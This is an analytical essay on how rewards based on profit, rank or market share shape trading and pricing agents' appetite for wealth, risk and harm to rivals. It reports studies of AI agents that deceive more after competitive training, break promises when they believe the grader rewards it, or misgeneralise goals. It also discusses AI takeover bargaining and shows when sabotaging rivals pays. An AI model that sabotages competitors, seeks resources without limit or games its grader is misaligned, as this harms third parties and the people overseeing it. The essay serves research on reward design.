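# Relative performance, market share or absolute profit: how the reward shapes acquisitive behaviour

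## Four ways to score an agent that earns money against others

Software agents already set prices, trade assets and run simulated shops in markets where other agents do the same. Whoever trains them has to choose a reward, the number that training tries to increase. It might be the money each agent makes, the margin by which it beats a benchmark, its rank or its market share. These rewards often encourage the same behaviour, but they differ in how they affect an agent's treatment of competitors, the risks it takes and how much wealth it keeps accumulating. Employers who write bonus contracts for fund managers and executives face much the same choice.

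### Reward, policy and training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a score. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the standard loop, in which the agent at each step observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action according to its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) and receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total Σ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An algorithmic trader might learn to place orders this way, with its realised profit as the reward. The training procedure uses the reward to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the agent need not have access to the reward formula.

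Multi-agent training puts several learners in one environment, where each one's actions affect the others' rewards. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (2026), every firm sets a price each round after seeing the prices of the last few rounds. Its reward is its revenue, calculated as price times number of customers, which equals its profit because costs are zero. Each firm has its own learning network and treats the other firms as part of the environment. It therefore treats a rival's price cut only as a change in the environment, which keeps changing because the rivals are learning too.

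The reward defined for an agent may differ from the quantity it is trained on. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) defines each seller's reward as its own revenue minus its own cost, but the overall objective is the average of those rewards across all sellers. An agent trained on that average would gain as much from a dollar of a rival's profit as from a dollar of its own. Judging a proposed reward therefore requires knowing which number drives each agent's updates.

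### Four rewards, three firms

Absolute profit is agent i's own revenue minus its own costs, whatever others earn: rᵢ = πᵢ = revenueᵢ − costᵢ. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending-machine business, uses a score of this kind, the agent's bank balance after a year.

A benchmark-relative reward subtracts a reference's result, bᵢ, from the agent's profit: rᵢ = πᵢ − bᵢ. The reference can be a stock index, the average of the agent's peers or a standard policy. In *CLaC @ FinMMEval 2026 Task 3*, Neagu, Khan and Kosseim (2026) trained agents to trade Bitcoin and Tesla shares. The reward was the log growth of the agent's portfolio minus the log growth of the asset's price, so an agent that buys and holds scores zero every day. *Trading-R1* (2025) likewise trains a language model on a stock's return minus the market's.

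A rank reward, or tournament, depends only on the agent's place. One common scale is rᵢ = (n − kᵢ)/(n − 1), where n is the number of competitors and kᵢ is the agent's place. It gives 1 for first place and 0 for last. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale to train language-model agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, though its competitors are several attempts by one model at the same request. Other schedules are possible, such as giving the whole reward to the winner.

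A market-share reward divides the agent's sales or wealth by the total for all agents: rᵢ = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), question-answering systems compete for users, and q is the query traffic a system receives within a time window.

In a hypothetical example, three firms sell the same product from different sites in one town. Each firm's reference is the profit that a standard policy would have made at its site.

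| Firm | Revenue | Cost | Absolute profit | Reference profit | Benchmark-relative | Rank reward | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 500 | 100 | 90 | +10 | 1 | 30% |
| B | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 0.5 | 50% |
| C | 400 | 350 | 50 | 20 | +30 | 0 | 20% |

Firm A wins on absolute profit and on rank, B on market share, and C against the benchmark. Rank gives the same order as profit because it is based on profit, but it ignores the size of the gaps, so A would still score 1 with a profit of 61. The benchmark produces a different winner only because each firm has its own reference. Measured against the three firms' average profit of 70, they would score +30, −10 and −20, and A would win again. Subtracting the same number from every firm's result never changes the order, but it can change what the agents do if they can affect that number.

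The scores show the same disagreements in real comparisons. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) put 20 language models into one simulated market as retailers that bid for stock and resell it. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest profit, 36,589 against 26,104 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Flash had the higher profit margin, 19.0% of revenue against 16.7%. Sometimes the scores agree. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B finished ahead of GPT-5 on both market share (15.0% to 14.2%) and earnings ($727 to $703).

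Changing the benchmark can also reverse a ranking. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight language models run eight competing companies for 500 simulated days. They scored each model on its company's final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value. GPT-6 Astra came first with a mean of about $117,000, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with about $98,000. Yan and colleagues also replaced each model in turn with a fixed rule-based manager in the same company. Sol had the larger gain over that manager, at about $132,000 compared with about $116,000 for Astra. The two measures average over different sets of runs, so part of the reversal may be due to chance.

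### Producing more and taking from others

Acquisition here means gaining control of money, customers, supplies or other resources. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* starts from the economist Vilfredo Pareto's distinction between putting effort into producing goods and putting it into "the appropriation of goods produced by others". A runner, for example, can win a race by running faster or by tripping the opponent. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in whether those people put their effort into innovation or into rent-seeking (pursuing income by capturing existing wealth) and organised crime. He also argued that the relative payoffs heavily influence this choice. If the same is true of trained agents, the reward formula is the place to intervene.

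Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) claims more broadly that goal-directed systems, almost whatever their goal, will have reason to look for new resources, use the ones they have more efficiently, and get hold of other people's by means ranging from trade to theft. Trade doesn't fit well in that last group, because a voluntary exchange can leave both sides better off. Competition can also create value. A shop that wins customers with a cheaper product takes sales from its rivals but benefits its buyers, so a rival's loss alone does not prove that anyone merely took something.

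*CEO Arena* measures how an agent affects the other companies in its market. When Astra replaced the rule-based manager, the seven other companies together ended up about $350,000 better off. Astra's market still lost money overall, but less than it would have under the rule-based manager. When Sol replaced that manager, the other companies ended up about $221,000 worse off, and the market as a whole ended up about $90,000 worse off despite Sol's own gain. Based on the accounts, Yan and colleagues hypothesise that Sol drew more customers to itself by spending heavily on marketing and capacity, while Astra trimmed idle stock and its rivals cut their own spending by more than they lost in revenue. Sol's effect on the whole market was negative in only two of three simulated economies. Still, two agents with similar profits had opposite effects on their competitors, and an absolute-profit score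 does not capture that difference. It also does not reward harm to competitors, which is a by-product under that score.

### What training leaves behind

There is a good deal of evidence that the reward still influences an agent's behaviour outside the training environment, which makes the choice of reward more important. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in a maze where it earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing and the detour took time. It had learned to gather keys while they were scarce. An agent that always needed more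 cash in training could plausibly go on gathering cash it had no use for.

Such habits can be fairly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach particular coloured shapes, then tested them with pairs of objects in 276 kinds of maze they had not met in training. They gave each object a single score per agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different goal. These are small networks in toy mazes, but the survival of early preferences counts against a plan to train agents on rivalry first and correct them later.

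A reward can also strengthen behaviour that isn't part of its formula. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates training runs that use the same reward function but vary the correlation between a trait and the quality of an action. The trait grows where the correlation is positive and shrinks where it is negative. By the same logic, if the profitable agents in a training market also tend to deprive their rivals of supplies, training on absolute profit will strengthen that behaviour.

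El and Zou (2025) give a more direct example in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had language models write pairs of competing sales pitches, campaign messages or social media posts, let a simulated audience choose between them, and trained the models on the winners. This amounts to a rank reward with two places. Rates of misrepresentation, disinformation and similar faults rose in nine of ten combinations of model and test. Some rises were small, such as one model's rate of misleading sales pitches, which went from 2.28% to 2.60%. The experiment had no comparison group trained on an absolute score, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the contest and how much from learning to persuade.

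More capable models may learn a more general habit of working out what the scorer rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. An agent with this habit would treat its competitors according to what it believes the score rewards, even if it is mistaken.

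### Why use relative scores at all

Absolute profit is the simplest of the four rewards, but designers have reasons to prefer the others. Relative scores are easy to compare. Someone who does not know the town can understand "second of three" but can't easily judge a profit of 60. Relative scores also remove the effect of luck that all the competitors share, such as a rising market.

The third reason is that relative scores still distinguish agents when every score rises. Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model grades each attempt separately, the grades cluster as the trained agent improves, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 1. The grader's inconsistency is then about as large as the differences between attempts. Common training methods divide by the spread of the grades, which magnifies this noise when the spread is tiny. Comparing attempts in pairs and ranking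 them restores a usable signal. The argument is strong for travel plans, where someone has to judge quality, but weaker for a simulated business, whose profit the simulator can calculate exactly.

*Ranked Reward* (2018) applies the idea to a single agent that solves optimisation puzzles. The agent earns +1 if it beats a threshold set by its own recent results, for example their 75th percentile, and −1 if it falls short. A coin toss decides ties, so the agent cannot reliably earn +1 by repeating its past results. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the pressure to improve ends only at a perfect score. Wealth has no maximum, so an agent rewarded this way for wealth would have no such end point.

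### Three questions for any candidate reward

Some rewards rise when a rival does worse, whether the cause is an accident or sabotage. Suppose a burst pipe costs firm B 40 in repairs and changes nothing else. A's and C's absolute profits stay the same, as do their results against a fixed reference. But B's profit falls to 20, below C's 50, so C moves up to second place and its rank reward rises from 0 to 0.5 without an extra sale. If the benchmark were the average of the three firms, it would fall, and both A and C would score higher. If the pipe also closed B's shop and its customers went home instead of buying elsewhere, A and C would gain market share too.

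The reward affects which risks an agent should take. C, at its original profit of 50, might be offered an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 150. The bet loses 45 on average, so an agent scored on absolute profit should refuse it. Under the rank reward, C is already last, so a loss can't lower its reward, while a win would raise its profit to 110 and put it first. Taking the bet raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.5.

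The rewards also differ in whether they satiate, meaning that beyond some point more wealth no longer raises the reward. Absolute profit does not satiate unless the designer adds a cap. Under a rank reward, a firm in first place gains nothing from one more dollar today, but it may want many more if a rival could catch up before the scoring ends. Market share reaches its maximum when the agent holds the entire market.

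## What each reward pays for, and when more wealth stops paying

The burst pipe raised A's and C's rewards under some scoring rules and left them unchanged under others. The value of a rival's loss measures this difference. It is the number of dollars an agent would have to gain to raise its reward as much as a one-dollar loss to a rival does. It equals the effect on the agent's reward of a rival losing a dollar, divided by the effect of the agent gaining one.

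### The value of a rival's loss

A rival's loss is worth nothing to an agent under absolute profit or a fixed benchmark, but it has value when the benchmark is built from the competitors' own results. For example, each of n agents might be rewarded for its profit minus the average profit of all n. An extra dollar of the agent's own profit also raises the average by 1/n, so its reward rises by (n − 1)/n. A dollar lost by a rival lowers the average and raises the agent's reward by 1/n. The rival's loss is therefore worth 1/(n − 1) dollars of the agent's own profit, which is one dollar with two agents, 50 cents with three and about a cent with a hundred. Under relative profit, πᵢ − βπⱼ, this value equals β, so the designer can set it directly.

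For market share, write w for the agent's wealth, R for its rivals' combined wealth and W = w + R for the total, so that the share is s = w/W. Then:

∂s/∂w = R/W² = (1 − s)/W

∂s/∂R = −w/W² = −s/W

Ignoring the sign, the ratio of the two effects is s/(1 − s). A rival's lost dollar is therefore worth 25 cents to an agent with a 20% share, one dollar at 50% and four dollars at 80%. In the three-firm town, where shares are measured by revenue, a rival's lost dollar is worth 25 cents to C, 43 cents to A and one dollar to B.

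The value climbs because a dominant agent's own growth mostly enlarges a total that is already largely its own. If it holds 80 of 100 dollars, gaining one more gives it 81 of 101, or 80.2%. If a rival loses a dollar instead, the agent has 80 of 99, or 80.8%. The gap widens for bigger changes. Share depends only on the ratio of w to R, so the agent can reach 88.9% either by doubling its own wealth, which takes 80 dollars of growth, or by halving its rivals' wealth, which takes 10 dollars of damage. At 80%, an agent could spend a dollar of its own on sabotage and still raise its share if it destroyed more than 25 cents of a rival's wealth. Whether sabotage is the better plan still depends on its expense and risks, including the chance of punishment.

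Rewarding share also favours taking wealth from rivals over producing it. A dollar taken from a rival raises an agent's share s of total wealth W by 1/W, while a newly earned dollar raises it by (1 − s)/W. The taken dollar therefore has 1/(1 − s) times the effect, which is 1.25 times at a 20% share, twice at 50% and five times at 80%. Absolute profit counts the two dollars equally, so it doesn't discourage theft but adds no extra incentive for it.

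Rewarding the logarithm or the square root of share changes the agent's appetite for risk. It doesn't change how much the agent values a rival's loss relative to its own gain, because any increasing function of share scales both values by the same factor.

A reward for rank changes only when a competitor changes place. C, with a profit of 50, gains nothing from a single extra dollar, but it moves up a place if it earns just over 10 more or if B, at 60, loses just over 10. A dollar lost by B therefore helps C close the gap as much as a dollar C earns. When results are uncertain, the value to C of a rival losing a dollar depends on how likely that dollar is to decide which of them ranks higher. Added up across all rivals, these values equal the value of one more dollar for C. A close competitor accounts for most of that total and a distant one for almost none.

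| Reward | Effect of own extra dollar | Effect of a rival's lost dollar | Value of the rival's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute profit, or profit minus a fixed benchmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit minus the average of n agents | (n − 1)/n | 1/n | 1/(n − 1) |
| Relative profit | 1 | β | β |
| Market share | (1 − s)/W | s/W | s/(1 − s) |
| Rank, with uncertain results | depends on all the gaps | depends on the gap to that rival | between 0 and 1; sums to 1 over all rivals |

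*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selecting systems on relative performance turns one agent's loss into another's gain and may produce undesirable dispositions. The table supports the first claim for every reward below the top row, but the gain ranges from a cent to several dollars, and it grows as the agent succeeds only under market share.

### Two agents, three agents and many

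Rewards based on market share, rank or relative profit are zero-sum, because their total across all firms is fixed. Market shares add up to 1, rank rewards on the scale from the previous section add up to n/2 (1.5 for three firms), and profits measured against the group's own average add up to zero.

With two agents, this rules out any deal that raises both expected rewards. Doubling both fortunes leaves their shares unchanged, and so does a feud that destroys half of each side's wealth. Such losses normally give both sides a reason to settle, but here they don't affect either reward. The one exception is a deal that reduces risk. Agents whose reward is a concave function of share (one with falling returns) would both take a certain half over a coin toss for everything.

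With a third agent, two agents can again gain by cooperating, but the third loses share. Suppose A holds 40 and B and C hold 30 each, and A and B find a joint project that earns each of them 10. The holdings become 50, 40 and 30, so A's share rises from 40% to 41.7% and B's from 30% to 33.3%. C's share falls from 30% to 25%, even though its holdings haven't changed.

The partners still have to agree on a split. If the project brought A 10 and B only 4, B would hold 34 of 114. Its share would fall from 30% to 29.8%, so it would do better to refuse, although the deal makes it richer. B needs at least 43 cents for every dollar that A gains, the same amount that a rival's loss of a dollar is worth to B. In *Cooperation under comparison*, Stark and Kosiorowski (2026) propose a new solution concept for cooperative games among people who dislike falling behind in this way.

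Among n agents of equal size, a rival's lost dollar is worth 1/(n − 1) dollars under a market-share reward, so B's demand would shrink to 10 cents on the dollar in a market of eleven. Relative rewards can still cause harm in large markets, for two reasons. First, an agent with 80% of the market values a rival's lost dollar at four dollars, however many competitors it has. Second, an action that costs every rival a dollar, such as buying up a supply they all need, is worth a dollar to an agent of average size, regardless of the number of rivals.

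### The relative-gains debate

Scholars of international relations argued over much the same problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mainly pursue their own gains and can therefore cooperate through institutions. Realists replied that in a world without a central government, a state has to worry about who gains more. Joseph Grieco put the realist view into a formula in 1988. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's article, gives it as U = V − k(W − V). Here V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain rather than total wealth as above, and k, which is greater than zero, measures how sensitive the state is to the gap.

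Grieco's formula can be rearranged as (1 + k)V − kW, so a one-dollar loss to the partner is worth k/(1 + k) dollars of the state's own gain. With k = 1, a state would refuse any agreement that brought it less than half of what its partner gained. However large k becomes, the partner's one-dollar loss is always worth less than a dollar. For an agent scored on market share, a rival's one-dollar loss is worth more than a dollar once the agent holds more than half the market, so it then has a stronger incentive to damage its rivals than any state the formula can describe, however suspicious.

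Robert Powell argued in 1991 that how much a state cares about relative gains depends on the constraints it faces, not on its preferences. A state might want only its own prosperity and still turn down a deal that benefits its partner more, because the partner could convert the extra gain into military or bargaining power and use it later. The same reasoning applies to trained agents. An agent rewarded for absolute profit gains nothing directly from a rival's loss. But an agent that plans ahead may still benefit from keeping a rival weak if that rival could use its money to undercut it or buy up its supplies next month. Changing the rules of the market might reduce that incentive, while changing the reward formula would not.

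*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and argues that the labels "absolute" and "relative" obscure more than they reveal. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed their contested border. Whatever goodwill followed, the land could go to only one side, so accepting the status quo was a loss for India relative to what it wanted. This seems right about territory and about a fixed pool of customers, but the distinction still matters to someone writing a reward. Two agents dividing a fixed pool are rivals under any reward, but if the pool can grow, whether they remain rivals depends on the reward.

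The argument about the number of competitors comes from Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that the effect is much weaker if the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each side does better by defecting, though both would prefer mutual cooperation), and weaker still with more than two competitors. Snidal made an exception for cases in which a few states are the central actors. The derivation for market share agrees with both the rule and the exception, but shows that the effect depends on market concentration rather than the number of competitors. Rank fits the rule less well, because adding a hundred tiny shops does not make two large ones compete any less with each other.

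Others have disputed the rule itself. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that it depends on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, Snidal modelled two states cooperating in the face of outsiders, and the conclusion fails for public goods, which benefit everyone, when many states are involved.

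The second objection holds for market share. If ten states have 100 each and one spends 5 on clearing a shipping lane worth 20 to every state, the contributor ends with 115 and the others with 120. All ten are richer, but the contributor's share has fallen from 10% to 9.6%. Contributors lose share whenever fewer than all ten states contribute, and if all ten do, each is back at 10%. The project is therefore never worthwhile on share alone, however large the benefit. Snidal's cooperators gain because outsiders do not, whereas a public good benefits outsiders too.

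### When wealth is enough

A reward for absolute profit keeps rising with wealth unless the designer caps it, even if each extra dollar adds less than the last. A logarithmic reward, for example, rises by the same amount each time wealth doubles, without limit. A bounded reward comes closer to satiating. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues for training AI systems to prefer safe modest sums to risky large ones, uses the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) as its running example. This function never stops rising, but it reaches 98% of its upper limit by $394.

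Market share looks as though it belongs with the bounded curves. If the rivals' 60 stays fixed, an agent reaches 40% with 40, 90% with 540 and 99% with 5,940, and it can never pass 100%. But the scale of this curve depends on what the rivals own, and no dollar amount fixes it. To hold a share t, the agent needs

w = R × t/(1 − t),

which grows in proportion to R. An agent with 40 of 100 must reach 80 to keep its 40% when its rivals' 60 becomes 120. Had it been rewarded for its own wealth up to a cap of 40, the rivals' growth would have made no difference. So share has an upper limit and falling returns, and still no fixed sum is enough. (Equally, 20 would do if the rivals had only 30. A share reward is indifferent to the amount of wealth in the world.)

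Under a market-share reward, an agent's reward also grows with its own money much as it would under linear profit, until the agent is a sizeable part of its market. For example, an agent with 1 dollar against its rivals' 999 almost exactly doubles its reward, from 0.1% to 0.1998%, by getting a second dollar.

A monopolist scored on share has 100% at any level of wealth above zero, so in the strict sense it is satiated. Its only remaining goal is to keep rivals out. Suppose it holds 100 and expects a newcomer with 1, which would cut its share to 99%. If it spent 99 of its 100 to keep the newcomer out, it would still score 100%, and an agent scored only once, at the end, should be willing to do that. An agent that expects further challengers has reason to keep a reserve. If it can't prevent entry at all, more wealth reduces the share it loses. For example, an entrant with 10 leaves it with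 90.9% if it has 100, and 99% if it has 1,000. In practice, then, a monopolist scored on share keeps accumulating for as long as entry is possible.

If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* reaches a similar result from a different starting point. It argues that a superintelligent AI with preferences that nothing could fully satisfy would not want humans to create another one, because it might then have to divide the universe's resources. This reason applies to absolute goals, but only if the newcomer draws on the same resources. An agent scored on its share would lose when the newcomer arrived, even if the newcomer brought its own resources and took none from anyone else.

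### Positional goods

Competition can persist even when the reward involves no comparison with others. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but didn't define it clearly. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs the concept as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, if at all, in the short or medium term without a loss of quality. Examples are Old Master paintings, seafront land and leadership jobs. Who gets them depends on how people rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. Three attractive jobs go to the three best-qualified applicants, however good the fourth may be.

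Suppose three firms want one of two harbour sites, and each would spend everything it has to get one. They hold 100, 60 and 50, so the two richest win the sites at a price just above 50. If everyone's wealth doubles, the same two firms win at a price just above 100. The third firm needed more than 60 to win a site before the doubling and needs more than 120 after it. Even if all three were trained only on absolute profit, the amount of money that is enough for a firm rises with its rivals' wealth, as it does under a market-share reward.

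Robert Frank defines a positional good differently, as one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, and most economists now use his definition. A suit, for example, can look shabby because colleagues have bought better ones. Tyssedal separates the two concepts because Hirsch's contests don't require anyone to care about comparisons or status, since people can want a place on the seafront simply to enjoy the sea. The top place in a ranking is positional in both senses, because it consists of a comparison and there is only one top place.

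Hirsch described competition for positional goods as a zero-sum game. Tyssedal calls this roughly right, because the supply of such goods is nearly fixed but can grow slightly. Hirsch worried more about waste. When more people compete for the same jobs, they spend longer in education only to end up where they would have been anyway, so the total result is negative. Agents that bid up the price of a fixed input, or build capacity only to outlast each other, could waste resources in the same way. A designer can remove the comparison with other agents from the reward, but that doesn't increase the supply of fixed inputs such as the harbour's two sites.

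### Room for deals with AI systems

Writers on AI safety have argued for some years that an AI that is easy to satisfy is easier to bargain with. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to a limit of n copies. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth has room for n copies. If n is as large as the universe could hold, it prefers the 10% chance. Salamon recommended investigating "resource-satiable" designs because they leave gains from trade.

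*Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values resources linearly, it would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. If it values them according to the bounded curve above, a payment of about $394 is enough, even with only a 51% chance that people keep their promise. The deal fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid.

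Neither argument carries over to an AI that values its share. Offered an even chance of owning everything or nothing, such an AI would want more than half of everything to give up the gamble, like the linear one. Rewarding the square root of its share would lower that threshold to a quarter, but that is still a quarter of the whole economy. If everyone else's wealth then doubled, the AI's share would fall to about 14% and it would have reason to renegotiate.

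Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply the idea to the distribution of a much larger economy. If world output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would give every person an annual income of $40,000. They therefore argue that people should get the resources to satisfy values that need only a small amount, even if they have little power. They restrict the principle to values that meet little direct opposition and compete with others only for resources. A wish for a tenth of all wealth does not qualify, because it would take a tenth of the economy at any size and directly opposes everyone else's wish for a larger share.

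The difference is just as large when the powerful party has the relative goal. If an agent's reward is a bounded function of its own wealth, giving away 0.1% of the economy reduces that reward by less and less as the economy grows, whereas an agent scored on its share loses a tenth of a percentage point however large the economy gets.

Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) comes closest to addressing relative goals. It considers two parties who each start with half of the world's resources and value resources logarithmically. Their interests are opposed when the total is fixed, but when it is about to grow a thousandfold, securing a good part of the growth matters far more than getting 90% instead of 50%, and grabbing for the larger share risks a conflict in which both lose the gains from growth.

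The table gives, for each reward, the chance of success above which a grab for 90% is better than an agreed half. In this calculation, a failed grab cancels the growth and leaves both parties with what they had.

| Growth of the total | Own wealth, linear | Own wealth, logarithmic | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 41% | 0% |
| 1,000 times | 56% | 92% | 0% |

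Drexler's conclusion holds up well for the logarithmic agent, which should leave the other half alone unless it is more than 92% sure of winning. For an agent scored on share, any chance of success justifies trying to take the other half, because losing a thousandfold expansion doesn't lower its share. If failure also took most of what the agent already had, it would need a better chance of success, but the threshold would be the same whether or not the economy was about to grow.

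Drexler acknowledges that concern for relative status can limit the effect, that abundance mitigates this "to some degree", and that a desire for power over others remains troublesome. Abundance does help when motives are mixed. An agent rewarded for the logarithm of its wealth plus its share has a threshold of 87% in the bottom row, not far below 92%. It is less clear that the mixture would stay the same, at least for people. *Polycentric status contests* argues, following Hirsch and Frank, that zero-sum contests for position become more prominent as societies grow richer and meet their basic needs. If so, growth might strengthen the concern for relative status that it is supposed to offset.

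The designer of a trained agent sets the mixture in its reward, but the agent may learn to want something different. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems the unintended things they want when these are easy to provide, and notes that preferences that are easy to satisfy can sound like ones that are hard to satisfy. A wish for a high score from the grader is easy to satisfy, since a developer can just record the score. An agent trained on market share might come to want a high market-share figure, or it might want actual control of its market, which no fixed payment would satisfy for long. Its training results could look the same in both cases.

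## How rewards for rank change the choice of risk

In the three-firm town, firm C was in last place and raised its expected rank reward by taking a bet that lost 45 on average. Besides rank, the appeal of such bets also depends on the number of prizes, the size of the gaps and the choices of the other competitors, and sometimes the leader is the one who gambles.

### Prizes that ignore the margin

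*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) sets out the standard model of a tournament. Two workers compete for a winner's prize W₁ and a smaller loser's prize W₂, both fixed in advance. Worker j's output is qⱼ = μⱼ + εⱼ, where μⱼ is the average output the worker chooses, at a cost C(μⱼ) that rises ever more steeply, and εⱼ is luck. The worker with the higher output wins, and the margin does not affect either worker's pay.

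Each worker raises μ until a little more output costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. For two equal workers, that point is where

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

g(0) is the probability density of a tie, so it measures how often luck leaves the two workers nearly level. Extra output changes the result only in close contests. Workers therefore try harder when the prizes are far apart or close finishes are common. An employer can set the gap between the prizes so that the right-hand side equals the value of one more unit of output. Workers who care only about their average pay then choose the same effort as they would if paid that value for each unit. Paying by rank is better when it is cheaper to see who did better than to measure by how much.

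Lazear and Rosen assumed that workers can't choose how widely their luck varies, and said in a footnote that this makes no difference if workers are indifferent to risk. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let workers choose both the spread and their effort, and found that in the only equilibrium they take excessive risk and make little effort. A worker who makes less effort falls behind on average, but a wider spread reduces the effect on the chance of winning. If each worker's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the density of the difference in luck at zero, g(0), is about 0.28/σ, so doubling the spread halves the return to effort. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest.

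Later models suggest that rewarding rank doesn't always reduce effort. In *Gambling in Contests* (2022), contestants can add any fair gamble to what their effort produces, but their output can't fall below zero. Allowing them to gamble can raise both effort and earnings. The floor makes effort useful, because a contestant who produces 20 on average can reach 100 through fair bets at most 20% of the time, while one who produces 30 can reach it up to 30% of the time. If losses were unlimited, both could reach 100 almost every time by accepting a small chance of an enormous loss. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) also lets contestants choose the distribution of their luck, and finds that giving the whole prize to the winner maximises expected effort for a wide variety of cost functions. Whether rank pay reduces effort therefore depends on which gambles agents can take,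 but its effect on their willingness to take risks is easier to predict.

### When a losing bet is worth taking

Suppose an agent is 10 points behind its only rival, and only the higher final score earns a reward. If the final gap is normally distributed around an expected deficit d with standard deviation s, the laggard's chance of winning is

P(win) = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With a standard deviation of 5, the laggard needs a swing of two standard deviations and wins 2.3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20, it needs only half of one and wins 31% of the time. If the wider spread costs it 2 expected points, it is effectively 12 behind and still wins 27% of the time. It could give up almost 30 points before the wide spread became as bad as the narrow one. (Harming the leader would also close the gap.)

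The leader's interests are exactly opposed to the trailing competitor's. Its chance of winning falls from 97.7% to 69% when the spread widens, so it should be willing to give up some expected points to prevent that.

An agent whose reward is linear in absolute profit has no reason to do either. Its expected reward depends only on its average profit, so it is indifferent between the two spreads when their averages are equal, and it rejects the wider one if choosing it lowers the average by 2 points, whether it is ahead or behind. This holds only if the reward is linear for losses too. If a simulated business with a balance of 10 takes an even bet of 50, it ends with 60 or owes 40. If the simulator scores any bankruptcy as zero, the average outcome of the bet rises from 10 to 30, and an agent scored on absolute profit will take it.

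What matters for rank is the spread of the gap, which can differ greatly from the spread of either agent's profit. If the two agents' results have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, then

s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂.

If the leader's and laggard's results each have a standard deviation of about 14, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 20 when the results are independent, but only 5 when their correlation is 0.94. The leader can therefore cut the laggard's chance of finishing ahead from 31% to 2.3% by copying the laggard's investments, even though this makes the leader's own profit no steadier. The laggard has to find a bet that the leader won't or can't match. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, reach the same conclusion for fund managers. The leader can copy any bet on the market as a whole, so a trailing fund gains nothing from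 one and should instead take risks specific to its own holdings.

### How many contestants win a prize

With more than two contestants, the appeal of risk also depends on how many of them win a prize. The table covers a large field of equally good contestants whose luck is independent, each with a standard deviation of 10. It shows how one contestant's chance of a prize changes if that contestant alone changes its standard deviation.

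| Who wins a prize | Spread of 5 | Spread of 10 | Spread of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
| Top 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 90% | 99.5% | 90% | 74% |

When only a tenth of contestants win, the score needed to win is well above average, so a typical contestant is behind, whereas when nine-tenths win, a typical contestant already has a lead to protect. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler derived the general rule in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*. Each contestant should increase its variability and reduce its correlation with the others if fewer than half win, and do the opposite if more than half win. When every contestant can adjust its variability, this remains the best choice whatever the others do.

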